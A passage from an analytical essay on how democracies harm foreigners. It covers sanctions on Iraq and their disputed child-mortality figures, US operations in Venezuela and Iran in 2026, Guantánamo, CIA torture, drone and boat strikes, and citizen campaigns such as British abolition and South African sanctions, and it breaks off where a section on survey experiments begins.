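A powerful state can also harm foreigners by refusing to trade with them. Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food at the time (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*), and the government quickly introduced rationing. An American-led force drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991, but the sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq could show that it had destroyed its weapons of mass destruction.

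MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) estimated that income per person in Iraq fell by about 80 percent, from around $3,500 to under $700. It also argued that embargoes do the most damage to health when many countries join them, they cover all trade, and the target depends heavily on imports. Iraq met all three conditions, and it had also lost much of its electricity and clean water to bombing. From the end of 1996 the UN let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine.

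In 1999 Unicef surveyed child deaths in cooperation with the Iraqi government. In the parts of Iraq that Saddam Hussein controlled, the death rate of children under five had apparently more than doubled, from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef calculated that about 500,000 fewer children would have died if the rate had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. Opponents of the sanctions cited that number for years, and Tony Blair later used the high death rate to defend the invasion.

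The reported rise in Iraqi child mortality probably never happened. *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (Dyson, 2009) compared the 1999 survey with two later ones, which asked mothers about the same years and found no sharp rise in the early 1990s. Dyson and Cetorelli later used a further survey to put the rate at roughly 40 per 1,000 throughout the decade. They concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the 1999 survey to turn world opinion against the sanctions, and suggested that officials had altered the data during entry or coerced the interviewers (Medical Xpress, 2017).

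The advocacy group GICJ disputes this in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, arguing that Iraqis held funerals for their children almost daily under the sanctions. That is very likely true, but it doesn't show that the death rate rose. With about 700,000 births a year, a rate of 40 per 1,000 means nearly 80 child deaths every day. Later surveys could have missed deaths in families that had fled the country, but it is implausible that this explains a gap of about 90 deaths per 1,000 births when several surveys agree.

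The sanctions may still have caused many deaths. Child death rates were falling in much of the Middle East in the 1990s, but Iraq's apparently stopped falling. LSE (2017), the London university where both researchers worked, noted that Iraq's rate was still about twice that of neighbouring countries. No one knows how much of this was due to the sanctions and how much to Saddam Hussein's wars and spending.

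Democracies shared responsibility for the sanctions on Iraq with the Soviet Union and China, which voted for them in 1990. By the late 1990s Russia, China and France wanted to relax them, but the United States and Britain could veto any change, and the embargo lasted until 2003. Russia and China also later voted for UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran.

### Sanctions and deaths worldwide

Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, estimated the worldwide death toll from sanctions using death rates by age group in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. The main difficulty is that countries under sanctions are often already at war or badly governed, so more people might have died there even without sanctions.

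To deal with this, they gave more weight to the countries without sanctions that most resembled the sanctioned ones, so that the two groups were similar on average. They also tested whether sanctions predicted later changes in death rates and whether death rates had already been rising before the sanctions began.

Sanctions raised the death rate of children under five by about 9 percent, and had a smaller effect on older people. Rodríguez and colleagues estimated that unilateral sanctions, which countries impose without the UN, were associated with 564,258 deaths a year, with a plausible range of about 368,000 to 761,000. This is similar to the number of people who die in wars. *Economic sanctions claim over half a million lives each year* (Raja, 2025) reports that most of the victims since 1970 were children under five.

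They found the strongest effects for American sanctions and no significant effect for UN sanctions. CEPR's *Sanctions Are as Deadly as Armed Conflicts* suggests this is because American sanctions often target a country's whole economy. Banks around the world also need dollars, so they tend to obey American rules even when their own governments have imposed no sanctions.

The result for UN sanctions is odd, because those on Iraq were among the strictest ever. The economists Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier had earlier found the reverse in a study of 98 countries, where UN sanctions shortened life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years and American ones by 0.4 to 0.5. Both studies found that sanctions kill people, but they differ on which ones do, which is a reason to doubt any precise global total.

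Critics had raised the main objection against Weisbrot's earlier work. In 2019 he and the economist Jeffrey Sachs blamed American sanctions for 40,000 deaths in Venezuela. Ricardo Hausmann and Frank Muci replied that Venezuela's economy had been collapsing for years before the toughest sanctions began, and that Colombia, which Weisbrot and Sachs had used for comparison, was too different to show what would have happened without them. The 2025 study uses many more countries and better methods, but it can adjust only for differences that appear in the data. Weisbrot co-directs CEPR, a Washington research institute that has long criticized American sanctions. Some health researchers found the results compelling, including Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond national resilience*, a letter in the same journal.

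Cuts in foreign aid can have similar effects. According to Stanford Global Health (2025), researchers who studied three decades of aid sanctions found that those lasting at least five years could cancel 64 percent of a poor country's progress in reducing deaths in childbirth and 26 percent of its progress in reducing deaths of children under five.

### Venezuela, 2026

On 3 January 2026 American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him and his wife out of the country. The United States said it aimed to try him for drug trafficking and "narco-terrorism". No Security Council resolution authorized the raid. Two days later Maduro told a Manhattan court that he was innocent and still president (ABC News, 2026). Venezuela buried dozens of soldiers killed in the raid (Garcia Cano, 2026). The United States reported no deaths among its forces.

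Maduro had stayed in power after a 2024 election that the opposition almost certainly won, but the United States did not install the opposition. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president under an American plan for stabilization, economic recovery and then a political transition, as Seelke explains in *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy*. Eleven months after the raid there was still no election date, though American officials had suggested late 2027 or early 2028. The opposition leader, María Corina Machado, returned from exile only in October, after several failed attempts to enter the country.

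The White House announced the terms of an oil agreement with Venezuela on 31 August. According to N+'s *Anuario 2026*, a private company will run 17 oil fields and the American defence department will hold 35 percent of the shares. The State Department can buy a fifth of the oil at the cost of extraction and has first claim on the rest. The White House said the rights could last up to 100 years, while Rodríguez said 25. Congress set aside $50 million for democracy programmes in Venezuela.

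By Monten and Downes's criteria, Venezuela has a better chance of becoming a democracy than Iraq or Afghanistan had, because it held competitive elections for four decades before 1999. But an American government that profits from its agreement with the acting president has a reason not to hurry the transition.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger attack, with nearly 900 airstrikes. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of officials, according to Business Standard's *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'*. Trump said the aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. Iran struck back at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and its leaders chose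 Khamenei's son to succeed him. UN investigators said in March that both the attacks and Iran's retaliation ran counter to the UN Charter, Global News reported.

On the first day an American missile strike destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. Iranian authorities first reported more than 150 dead, about 120 of them schoolchildren, and later 175 or more. In September the UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another, on a sports centre in Lamerd, were war crimes. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), their report found that American forces believed a senior Iranian commander was at the school, but did too little to check and acted recklessly. Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose, and the Pentagon has not published its own findings. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on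 plight of civilians* (2026) reports 22 civilians killed at Lamerd, whereas Ynet reports 22 killed and wounded.

The same investigators found that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity while crushing protests that began in December 2025. Its forces killed at least 221 children and detained tens of thousands of people. The American-led war therefore endangered people whose own government was already killing them, and ending that repression was not among the war's stated military aims.

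More than 3,000 Iranians and 13 members of the American forces had reportedly died by mid-June, according to The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026). Business Standard put the number of Iranian civilians killed at about 1,700 by late July. A June agreement to end the fighting broke down within weeks. Iran said American attacks around the start of September killed another 18 people, according to CNA's *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (2026). Trump declared the military action "effectively over" on 9 November, six days after his party lost both houses of Congress in elections in which the war and fuel prices were issues.

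These operations are evidence about democracies only if the United States still counted as one at the time, and the Center for Systemic Peace had stopped classifying it as one in January 2025. But earlier presidents also acted without Security Council approval, as in Kosovo and Iraq, and some secretly tried to remove elected governments, so a lower democracy score cannot fully explain these operations.

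The UN reimposed its sanctions on Iran in September 2025. Stanford FSI's *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war* describes research showing that similar measures before 2015 badly damaged Iran's health system. The United States has also blockaded Iranian ports for most of the time since April 2026. On 1 December Trump said the blockade would last "as long as we need" and that he no longer wanted an agreement, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Three days later Iran was still keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed to most shipping, and CBS News reported that American forces had turned back at least 163 ships. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that people in Iran faced regular power cuts and possible bread rationing as winter began.

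## Detention, torture and targeted killing of foreigners since 2001

After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, the United States captured or killed thousands of suspected terrorists, often far from any battlefield. A few were American citizens. Officials suspected these citizens of much the same things as the foreigners, so the government's treatment of the two groups is a good test of whether a democracy protects foreigners as well as it protects its own citizens.

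### Prisoners from one fort

In November 2001 several hundred captured Taliban fighters, most of them foreigners, rose against their Afghan guards in a fort called Qala-i-Jangi. Two of the survivors were Americans. US marines at first kept one of them, John Walker Lindh, a 20-year-old from California, naked and taped to a stretcher in a shipping container. Within two months he was in Virginia, where he had lawyers and was due to appear in an ordinary court. He pleaded guilty to aiding the Taliban and served 17 years of a 20-year sentence.

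The military sent Yaser Hamdi, who had grown up in Saudi Arabia, to a new prison at Guantánamo Bay, an American naval base in Cuba, along with foreign prisoners. In April 2002 officials discovered that he had been born in Louisiana and moved him to a navy jail in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2004 that a citizen must have a fair chance to dispute the reasons for his detention. The government never charged him, and sent him to Saudi Arabia that autumn after he agreed to give up his American citizenship.

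American citizenship did not fully protect detainees. The military held José Padilla, an American whom the FBI had arrested in Chicago, for three and a half years before the government charged him with a crime. But it held foreigners at Guantánamo, where officials believed no American court could hear their cases.

### Guantánamo

The prison at Guantanamo Bay opened on 11 January 2002 and has held 780 prisoners in all, according to Wright (2026), in *24 years after 9/11, 15 Are Still Imprisoned*. The number held at one time peaked at 684 in June 2003 (CNN, *Guantanamo Bay Naval Station Fast Facts*, 2026). Researchers at Seton Hall law school found in 2006 that Pakistan or Afghan militias had handed over 86 percent of the men whose files they studied, at a time when the United States was offering large rewards. The rewards gave captors a reason to hand over innocent people, but the files don't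 show how often captors were paid. Wright, a retired colonel who wants the prison closed, goes further than this evidence in claiming that the United States bought 86 percent of the prisoners.

George W. Bush's administration transferred more than 500 prisoners out of Guantánamo. When Barack Obama left office, 41 remained. Donald Trump released one in his first term and Joe Biden released 25, but nobody has left since Trump returned in 2025. Twelve of the remaining 15 came from secret CIA prisons. Congress forbids moving any of them to the United States, so closing the prison would mean finding other countries to take them all. La Nación's *Así está hoy Guantánamo a 24 años de abrir* (2026) reported that 800 soldiers and civilians worked there. The men whom prosecutors accuse of planning the 2001 attacks still had no trial date. In 2023 a military judge threw out another defendant's confessions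 because the CIA had obtained them by torture.

From 2004 to 2008 the Supreme Court and Congress disputed whether foreigners held at Guantánamo could challenge their detention in court. The Court ruled in *Rasul v. Bush* (June 2004) that they could, and Congress took that right away in December 2005. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) the Court ruled that the new law did not apply to pending cases, and that the president's military trials broke American law and the Geneva Conventions. Congress then removed the right again. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (June 2008) the Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution gave the prisoners this right, so Congress could not simply abolish it.

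By then the government had already released about 500 of the men, some under pressure from allied governments such as Britain. Seton Hall researchers found that prisoners won 59 percent of the first 34 cases that judges decided after *Boumediene*. In 2010 an appeals court told judges to be less demanding about the government's evidence, and prisoners won only one of the next 12. The right also depended on where the government held a prisoner. The Court had stressed that the United States fully controlled Guantánamo, and in 2010 the same appeals court refused to extend the ruling to Bagram, an American base in Afghanistan.

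### The CIA's secret prisons

*Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2014) found that the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad, starting in 2002. At least 26 did not meet the government's standard for detention. One was a man with an intellectual disability, whom officers held only to pressure a relative.

The CIA used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 prisoners. Interrogators slammed them against walls, put some in ice water and kept some awake for up to 180 hours. They waterboarded three, pouring water over each man's covered face until he felt he was drowning. In November 2002 a prisoner named Gul Rahman died, probably of cold, after officers left him half naked and chained to a concrete floor. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence,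 concluded that prisoners had been tortured "under any common meaning of the term".

The committee also checked the 20 successes that the CIA cited most often to justify the programme. In some, it found no link between the success and anything a prisoner had said. In the rest, the CIA already had the information from another source or had got it before using the techniques. Seven of the 39 prisoners gave no intelligence at all.

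The CIA (2014) released its reply, written the year before. It admitted that it had been unprepared, had detained some people on flawed legal grounds and had not held enough of its staff accountable. It rejected the committee's conclusion about intelligence, arguing that information from prisoners had helped to stop plots and find Osama bin Laden. But it said that no one could know whether it could have got the same information without the harsh techniques. This was a large concession, because its lawyers and the Justice Department had justified the techniques as necessary to save lives.

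The CIA also pointed out that the committee's staff had read millions of pages but interviewed nobody, because a criminal investigation was under way. KEYT reports that six of the committee's seven Republicans dissented and had "no doubt" that the programme had saved lives. Whether the programme produced useful intelligence is therefore still partly in dispute, but the CIA did not deny most of the abuse.

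Few people outside the CIA could have stopped its detention program early. Until September 2006, the only members of the Senate Intelligence Committee the agency told about the program were the chairman and vice-chairman, and by then 117 of the 119 prisoners had already entered its custody. CIA records show that no officer briefed the president on the specific interrogation techniques before April 2006, though Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had approved waterboarding in 2002. Voters re-elected him in November 2004, a year before *The Washington Post* revealed the secret prisons.

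According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA's detention and interrogation programme had largely ended by 2006 because of press reports, legal worries and the refusal of other countries to host it. All but one of the host countries eventually made the CIA move its prisoners. Obama banned the programme's interrogation techniques in January 2009, and Congress wrote most of that ban into law in 2015.

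### Prisoners sent to other governments

The CIA also handed suspects to autocracies. In 2002 it sent Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi to Egypt, where he said under torture that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated this claim to the UN a few weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Al-Libi later withdrew it.

The same year, American officials stopped Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, as he changed planes in New York. They sent him to Syria, where interrogators beat him with cables and held him for ten months in a cell the size of a grave. A Canadian inquiry cleared him, and Canada paid him about C$10 million for its role in his treatment. American judges dismissed his lawsuit without deciding whether officials had broken the law.

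Khaled el-Masri, a German car salesman whose name resembled a suspect's, spent four months in a CIA prison in Afghanistan. American courts dismissed his lawsuit too, to protect state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia, whose police had seized him, to pay him €60,000. The CIA reprimanded lawyers who had given flawed advice in his case, but not the officer who had pressed for his detention. Arar and el-Masri were citizens of friendly democracies with independent courts, while the many Yemenis, Afghans and Egyptians in similar positions had little chance of even this limited redress.

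### Abu Ghraib

In late 2003 American soldiers at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, stripped Iraqi prisoners, threatened them with dogs, piled them on top of one another and photographed them. In January 2004 a military policeman, Joseph Darby, gave the pictures to army investigators. CBS broadcast them in April, and an army report that found "sadistic, blatant, and wanton" abuse leaked at about the same time.

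Courts martial convicted 11 soldiers over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The longest sentence was ten years, of which the soldier served six and a half. The army demoted one general, and the only officer it put on trial ended up with no conviction. Manadel al-Jamadi died at the prison during a CIA interrogation. Military doctors ruled his death a homicide, but no one went to prison for it.

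Officials at first blamed a few undisciplined guards. In 2008 the bipartisan Senate Armed Services Committee concluded that senior officials' approval of harsh methods had led soldiers to think such treatment was acceptable. Similar methods had been used at Guantánamo and in Afghanistan before Iraq, which supports the committee's view.

### Counting deaths from drone strikes

The United States has used drones to kill suspected militants since 2002. Many of the strikes were in war zones, above all Afghanistan, and most of the others were in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In 2016 the Obama administration published a count of deaths from 473 strikes carried out from 2009 to 2015 outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British group that tracked the strikes, estimated a much higher number of civilian deaths than the government did.

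| Source | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 64–116 | 0.14–0.25 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 380–801 | 0.8–1.7 |

The Bureau and the government used different evidence. The Bureau collected reports from local and international media, witnesses and officials, and some of its sources may have repeated militants' false claims. The government had video and intercepted messages, but aerial video can't show who is inside a building.

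They may also have disagreed about who was a civilian. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that officials counted every man of fighting age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later cleared him. The government denied doing this when it published its figures. But it also carried out "signature strikes", which targeted unidentified people based on their behavior. If it mistook a farmer for a fighter before a strike, it could easily repeat the mistake when counting the dead.

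The best check on the official drone figures comes from a different campaign, the coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 of these strikes and reported in 2017 that one in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the coalition admitted. The drone figures are probably too low as well, though not by the same factor. In 2019, Trump cancelled the requirement to publish them.

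Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, got more legal attention than other targets, but not a trial. He was a preacher born in New Mexico who had joined al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, and officials said he helped to plan attacks. Justice Department lawyers concluded in a long opinion that the Constitution allowed the government to kill him if he was an imminent threat and capture was not feasible. His father sued to stop the killing, but a judge dismissed the case. A drone killed al-Awlaki in September 2011, and two weeks later another killed his 16-year-old son, also an American. Officials said they had not targeted the son.

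Apologies also varied by nationality. After a strike in 2015 accidentally killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, one American and one Italian, Obama apologized on television. Relatives of Pakistani and Yemeni civilians killed in strikes rarely received even an official acknowledgement.

### Strikes on boats

On 2 September 2025 the United States began destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it said were carrying drugs. By 30 November 2026 it had disclosed 73 strikes, which killed at least 246 people by the Associated Press's count and 249 by UPI's, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The military had released videos of burning boats but no proof that any of them carried drugs.

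Before the US military strikes, the Coast Guard arrested suspected smugglers, who had the same rights as any other defendant (Bertrand 2026, *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes on three*). The Trump administration now argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with cartels, which would let soldiers kill cartel members as enemy fighters. The administration relies on a classified legal opinion and a secret list of at least two dozen groups.

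Ben Saul, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, rejected this in September 2026. He called the attacks "serial extrajudicial killings" and found reasonable grounds to believe they were crimes against humanity, in a passage quoted in Truthout's *UN Report Finds US Boat Strikes Violate International Law*. He argued that cartels had made no armed attack on the United States and that selling drugs which may later kill a user is not an imminent threat to life. Common Dreams' *UN Expert Says Trump 'Murder' Spree at Sea May Constitute 'Crimes Against* adds that the dead reportedly included fishermen and migrants.

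Saul has the stronger case. If selling a dangerous product counted as an armed attack, governments could treat many ordinary crimes as war. The killing of two survivors of the first strike as they tried to climb back onto their boat would probably be illegal even in a war. The Pentagon says the survivors might still have been in the fight, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*.

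The administration admitted this second strike in December 2025, after *The Washington Post* reported it. Later that month, the military reported four men in the water to the Coast Guard instead of attacking them again, according to The Maritime Executive's *Search Launched for Four Survivors After U.S. Strike on Three Drug Boats*. Publicity may have contributed to that decision, although the military had already rescued two survivors in October.

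### Which checks worked

| Conduct | What exposed or limited it | Time it took | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse at Abu Ghraib | A soldier, then the press | About 6 months | 11 soldiers convicted |
| CIA prisons | Press, host countries, courts, inspector general | 3 years 8 months to the main press report | 16 staff and contractors disciplined |
| Detention at Guantánamo without court review | Supreme Court | 2½ years to *Rasul*, almost 6½ to *Boumediene* | Nobody |
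| Drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, August 2021 | Press | 19 days | Nobody |
| Second strike on boat survivors, September 2025 | Press | About 3 months | Nobody by September 2026 |

The press usually exposed abuses first, relying on people inside the government who were willing to talk. The CIA's inspector general learned of the secret prisons only after a prisoner had died. His 2004 review led the agency to suspend the interrogation techniques for a time, but CIA leaders twice overruled recommendations to discipline staff. A special prosecutor examined about 100 cases and charged nobody. One CIA contractor, David Passaro, went to prison for beating an Afghan prisoner who died. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had spoken publicly about waterboarding, went to prison for revealing a colleague's name.

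Congress was a weak check at first. Its 2005 law banning cruel treatment of prisoners also kept them out of court. In 2008 it passed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the army's interrogation methods, but Bush vetoed it. The Senate study appeared just over seven years after the CIA last used the techniques.

The boat strikes show the limits of exposure, because the government announces them itself, often with video, and reporters have little left to uncover except the victims' names and the evidence against them. Only the courts, Congress or the president could stop them. By the end of 2025, both houses had voted down attempts to end the campaign, as Common Dreams' *Trump Ends 2025 by Bombing More Boats* reports. Two lawsuits, one by relatives of two dead Trinidadians and one by Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike, were still at an early stage in December 2026.

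### Russia

Russian forces also detained, tortured and killed suspects in Chechnya, who were Russian citizens. Human Rights Watch estimated that between 3,000 and 5,000 people disappeared there after 1999, many after soldiers took them from their homes. Russian courts convicted some soldiers, most famously Colonel Yuri Budanov, who served more than eight years for murdering an 18-year-old woman. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in more than 200 Chechen cases. The government usually paid the compensation but hardly ever prosecuted anyone.

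Gunmen murdered the journalist Anna Politkovskaya in 2006 and Natalia Estemirova of the human rights group Memorial in 2009. Both had investigated abuses in Chechnya. In 2014 a Moscow court convicted the man who shot Politkovskaya and four accomplices, but the authorities have never identified who ordered her murder. In 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ordered Memorial to close, and in 2022 Russia left the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights.

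The UN's commission of inquiry concluded in 2024 that Russian authorities had committed torture as a crime against humanity in occupied Ukraine. More than nine in ten of the released Ukrainian prisoners of war whom UN monitors interviewed said their captors had tortured them. American forces appear to have abused far fewer of their prisoners, and some of the worst methods ended once they became public. In April 2022, two weeks after pictures emerged of bodies in the streets of Bucha, Vladimir Putin gave an honorary title to the brigade that Ukraine accused of the killings. American leaders also sometimes protected men who had killed civilians. In December 2020 Trump pardoned four security guards whom American courts had convicted over the 2007 shooting of Iraqis in a Baghdad square.

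## When citizens restrained their government's conduct abroad

The courts, reporters and officials who limited American detention and torture after 2001 mostly acted after prisoners had suffered. Organized citizens have occasionally done more, making governments give up a profitable abuse, open secret files or stop doing business with an oppressive regime. These campaigns are the best evidence that democracy can protect people who have no vote in it, although similar campaigns failed.

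### Britain and the slave trade

In the 1790s traders brought about 771,000 enslaved Africans to the Americas, roughly half of them in British ships. Opponents of the trade, many of them Quakers, founded a committee in London in 1787 to coordinate groups across the country. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape 1999) reports that in 1791–92 opponents sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, nearly one for every five British men.

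In 1792 the House of Commons voted to abolish the slave trade, but the Lords shelved the bill. War with revolutionary France then made any reform look dangerous, and several more bills failed. Parliament banned the trade only in 1807, after a coalition led by reform-minded Whigs took office. By then British ships had carried several hundred thousand more people into slavery.

Pressure from voters can't explain abolition, since fewer people had elected Parliament than had signed the petitions of 1792. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the aristocrats who ruled Britain wanted to look responsive to the public, and that abolition was easier to concede than a wider franchise or equal rights for Catholics. The planters had only 20 to 36 committed supporters in the Commons.

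Votes mattered more after the 1832 reform widened the franchise. Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England, then made up about 21 percent of voters, and many put slavery above every other issue. The two main parties were 4 to 16 points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so either risked losing by offending them. In 1833 campaigners collected nearly 1.5 million signatures against slavery, and Parliament passed a law to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies. Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation and paid the slaves nothing.

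Britain also tried to stop other countries' slave traders. The navy kept fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835 and about 30 from 1844. It captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people in total, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). By comparison, traders shipped 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. They switched to the flags of countries that refused to let the British search their ships. The trade fell sharply only after Brazil passed an effective ban in September 1850, a few months after British warships had entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships.

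### What abolition cost and why Britons paid

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, in opposing the slave trade and slavery, and that the effort cost 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

Most of the cost was business that Britain lost when it stopped profiting from its own abuse. The largest item, 0.55 percent of national income a year, was the lost slave trade and the sale of goods to slave traders. The navy, diplomats and courts cost only 0.05 percent. The estimate is rough. The listed items add up to 1.95 percent rather than 1.78, and some of the merchants and ships that left these trades must have found other work.

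The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer profitable. He thought the sugar colonies were already declining and abolition suited British industry. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were thriving when Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. Their share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07. In the 35 years after abolition, their sugar output fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

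Most historians now accept Seymour Drescher's argument that Britain acted against its economic interests when it abolished its slave trade in 1807. Eric Williams, who argued that abolition followed the economic decline of the West Indian colonies, has a better case for 1833, when Parliament voted to end slavery there. The colonies mattered less to Britain by then, but they had declined partly because Parliament had cut off their supply of slaves.

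Kaufmann and Pape don't think sympathy for Africans explains the sacrifice either. Many abolitionists believed that God would punish Britain for slavery. Dissenters also saw the planters as allies of the church and aristocracy that restricted their own rights at home. If this is right, campaigners sacrificed so much because they were trying to reform their own country, and few people would sacrifice as much purely for foreigners.

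Even this commitment had limits. Until 1846 British consumers paid about £5 million a year more for sugar because import duties favoured Britain's own colonies. Parliament then equalized the duties, and planters in Cuba and Brazil bought more slaves to meet British demand.

Abolition also gave Britain a reason to conquer. It bombarded Lagos in 1851 and annexed it in 1861, both times citing the slave trade. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) argues that the campaign led to a new idea of military intervention and became a standard justification for "civilisational" action. Leopold II, for example, presented his rule in the Congo as a fight against slavery.

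### The Church Committee

In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had illegally spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. A month later the Senate set up an investigation led by Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. His committee found that the CIA had carried out about 900 major covert projects since 1961, and that officials had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. As with abolition, outsiders benefited from a campaign largely about wrongs at home.

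Congress had already passed a law in 1974 that required the president to approve each covert operation personally and report it to Congress. President Gerald Ford then banned political assassination in 1976. Each house of Congress set up a permanent intelligence committee, and Congress cut off covert aid to rebels in Angola.

These limits held only in part. Congress lifted the Angola ban in 1985. In 1984 it had banned military aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, but White House staff secretly sold missiles to Iran and passed some of the money to the Contras. A Lebanese magazine exposed the Iran deal in 1986. Courts convicted several officials, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people in 1992.

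The assassination ban still stands, but government lawyers say it does not cover killing in self-defence or armed conflict. That reading allowed the drone strikes after 2001, and in February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. The intelligence committees often supported covert operations, such as arming Afghan rebels in the 1980s, and most of their members did not learn of the CIA's secret prisons until 2006. The reforms forced presidents to share some decisions with Congress, but this protected foreigners only when Congress disagreed with the president.

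### Sanctions against South Africa

Under apartheid, South Africa's white government denied the Black majority the vote. President Ronald Reagan opposed broad sanctions and preferred to persuade the government, a policy his officials called "constructive engagement". In November 1984 American campaigners began daily protests at the South African embassy in Washington, and police arrested thousands of them over the following year. Students pressed universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa, while television showed South African police attacking protesters.

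In 1986 Congress passed a bill banning new American investment in South Africa and imports of its coal, steel, uranium and farm products. Reagan vetoed it. The House overrode him by 313 to 83 and the Senate by 78 to 21, where 31 Republicans voted against him. Republicans were defending a narrow Senate majority in elections a month later, and some did not want Black voters and young people to associate them with apartheid.

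The political scientist Audie Klotz, whom Kaufmann and Pape cite, thinks that domestic politics alone does not explain the sanctions on South Africa, and that the spread of racial equality as a norm limited what politicians could defend. Domestic politics and the norm were probably both necessary. Members of Congress had introduced sanctions bills without success since 1972, although apartheid was just as unjust then.

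The sanctions also cost the United States little, because South Africa bought less than 1 percent of American exports. It is hard to say how much the sanctions achieved. South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, released Nelson Mandela in 1990 and began to dismantle apartheid, but foreign banks had damaged the economy in 1985 by refusing to renew loans. Black South Africans had also made parts of the country ungovernable, and the end of the Cold War made white leaders less afraid of communism.

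### Campaigns that failed

In 1898 the United States defeated Spain and agreed to buy the Philippines for $20 million. Opponents of annexation founded the Anti-Imperialist League in Boston that November. Its supporters included Mark Twain, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie and the union leader Samuel Gompers, and it soon claimed about 30,000 members.

The League nearly succeeded at the start. In February 1899 the Senate approved the treaty with one vote more than it needed. A proposal to promise the Filipinos independence failed on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. By then American troops were fighting Filipino forces. The war killed about 4,200 Americans, some 20,000 Filipino fighters and at least 200,000 civilians, most of whom died of hunger and disease.

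The American public knew a good deal about how the army fought. The League published letters in which soldiers described burning villages and killing prisoners, and in 1902 a Senate committee heard testimony about torture. A court martial convicted General Jacob Smith, who had told an officer to turn the island of Samar into a "howling wilderness", but his only punishment was a reprimand and retirement.

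The Anti-Imperialist League could not turn publicity into votes. The Democrat William Jennings Bryan campaigned against imperialism in the 1900 presidential election, but many of the League's wealthy members disliked his plan to expand the money supply, and Carnegie supported Bryan's opponent, William McKinley. McKinley won by more than he had in 1896. Some opponents of annexation cared little about Filipinos and simply did not want them as fellow citizens.

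Congress promised the Philippines independence in 1916. In 1934 it set a date, partly because American farmers and unions wanted to keep out Filipino sugar and workers. The Philippines became independent in 1946.

Protesters also failed to stop Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq. Estimates of the number who marched in London on 15 February 2003 range from 750,000 to 2 million. A month later 139 Labour MPs voted against their own government, but Tony Blair won the vote easily because the Conservatives supported the war. He also won the next election, though with a smaller majority.

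### How voters weigh foreign lives

Campaigners can succeed only if enough citizens care about outsiders. Researchers test whether citizens care with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read slightly different versions of a story and then answer the same questions.

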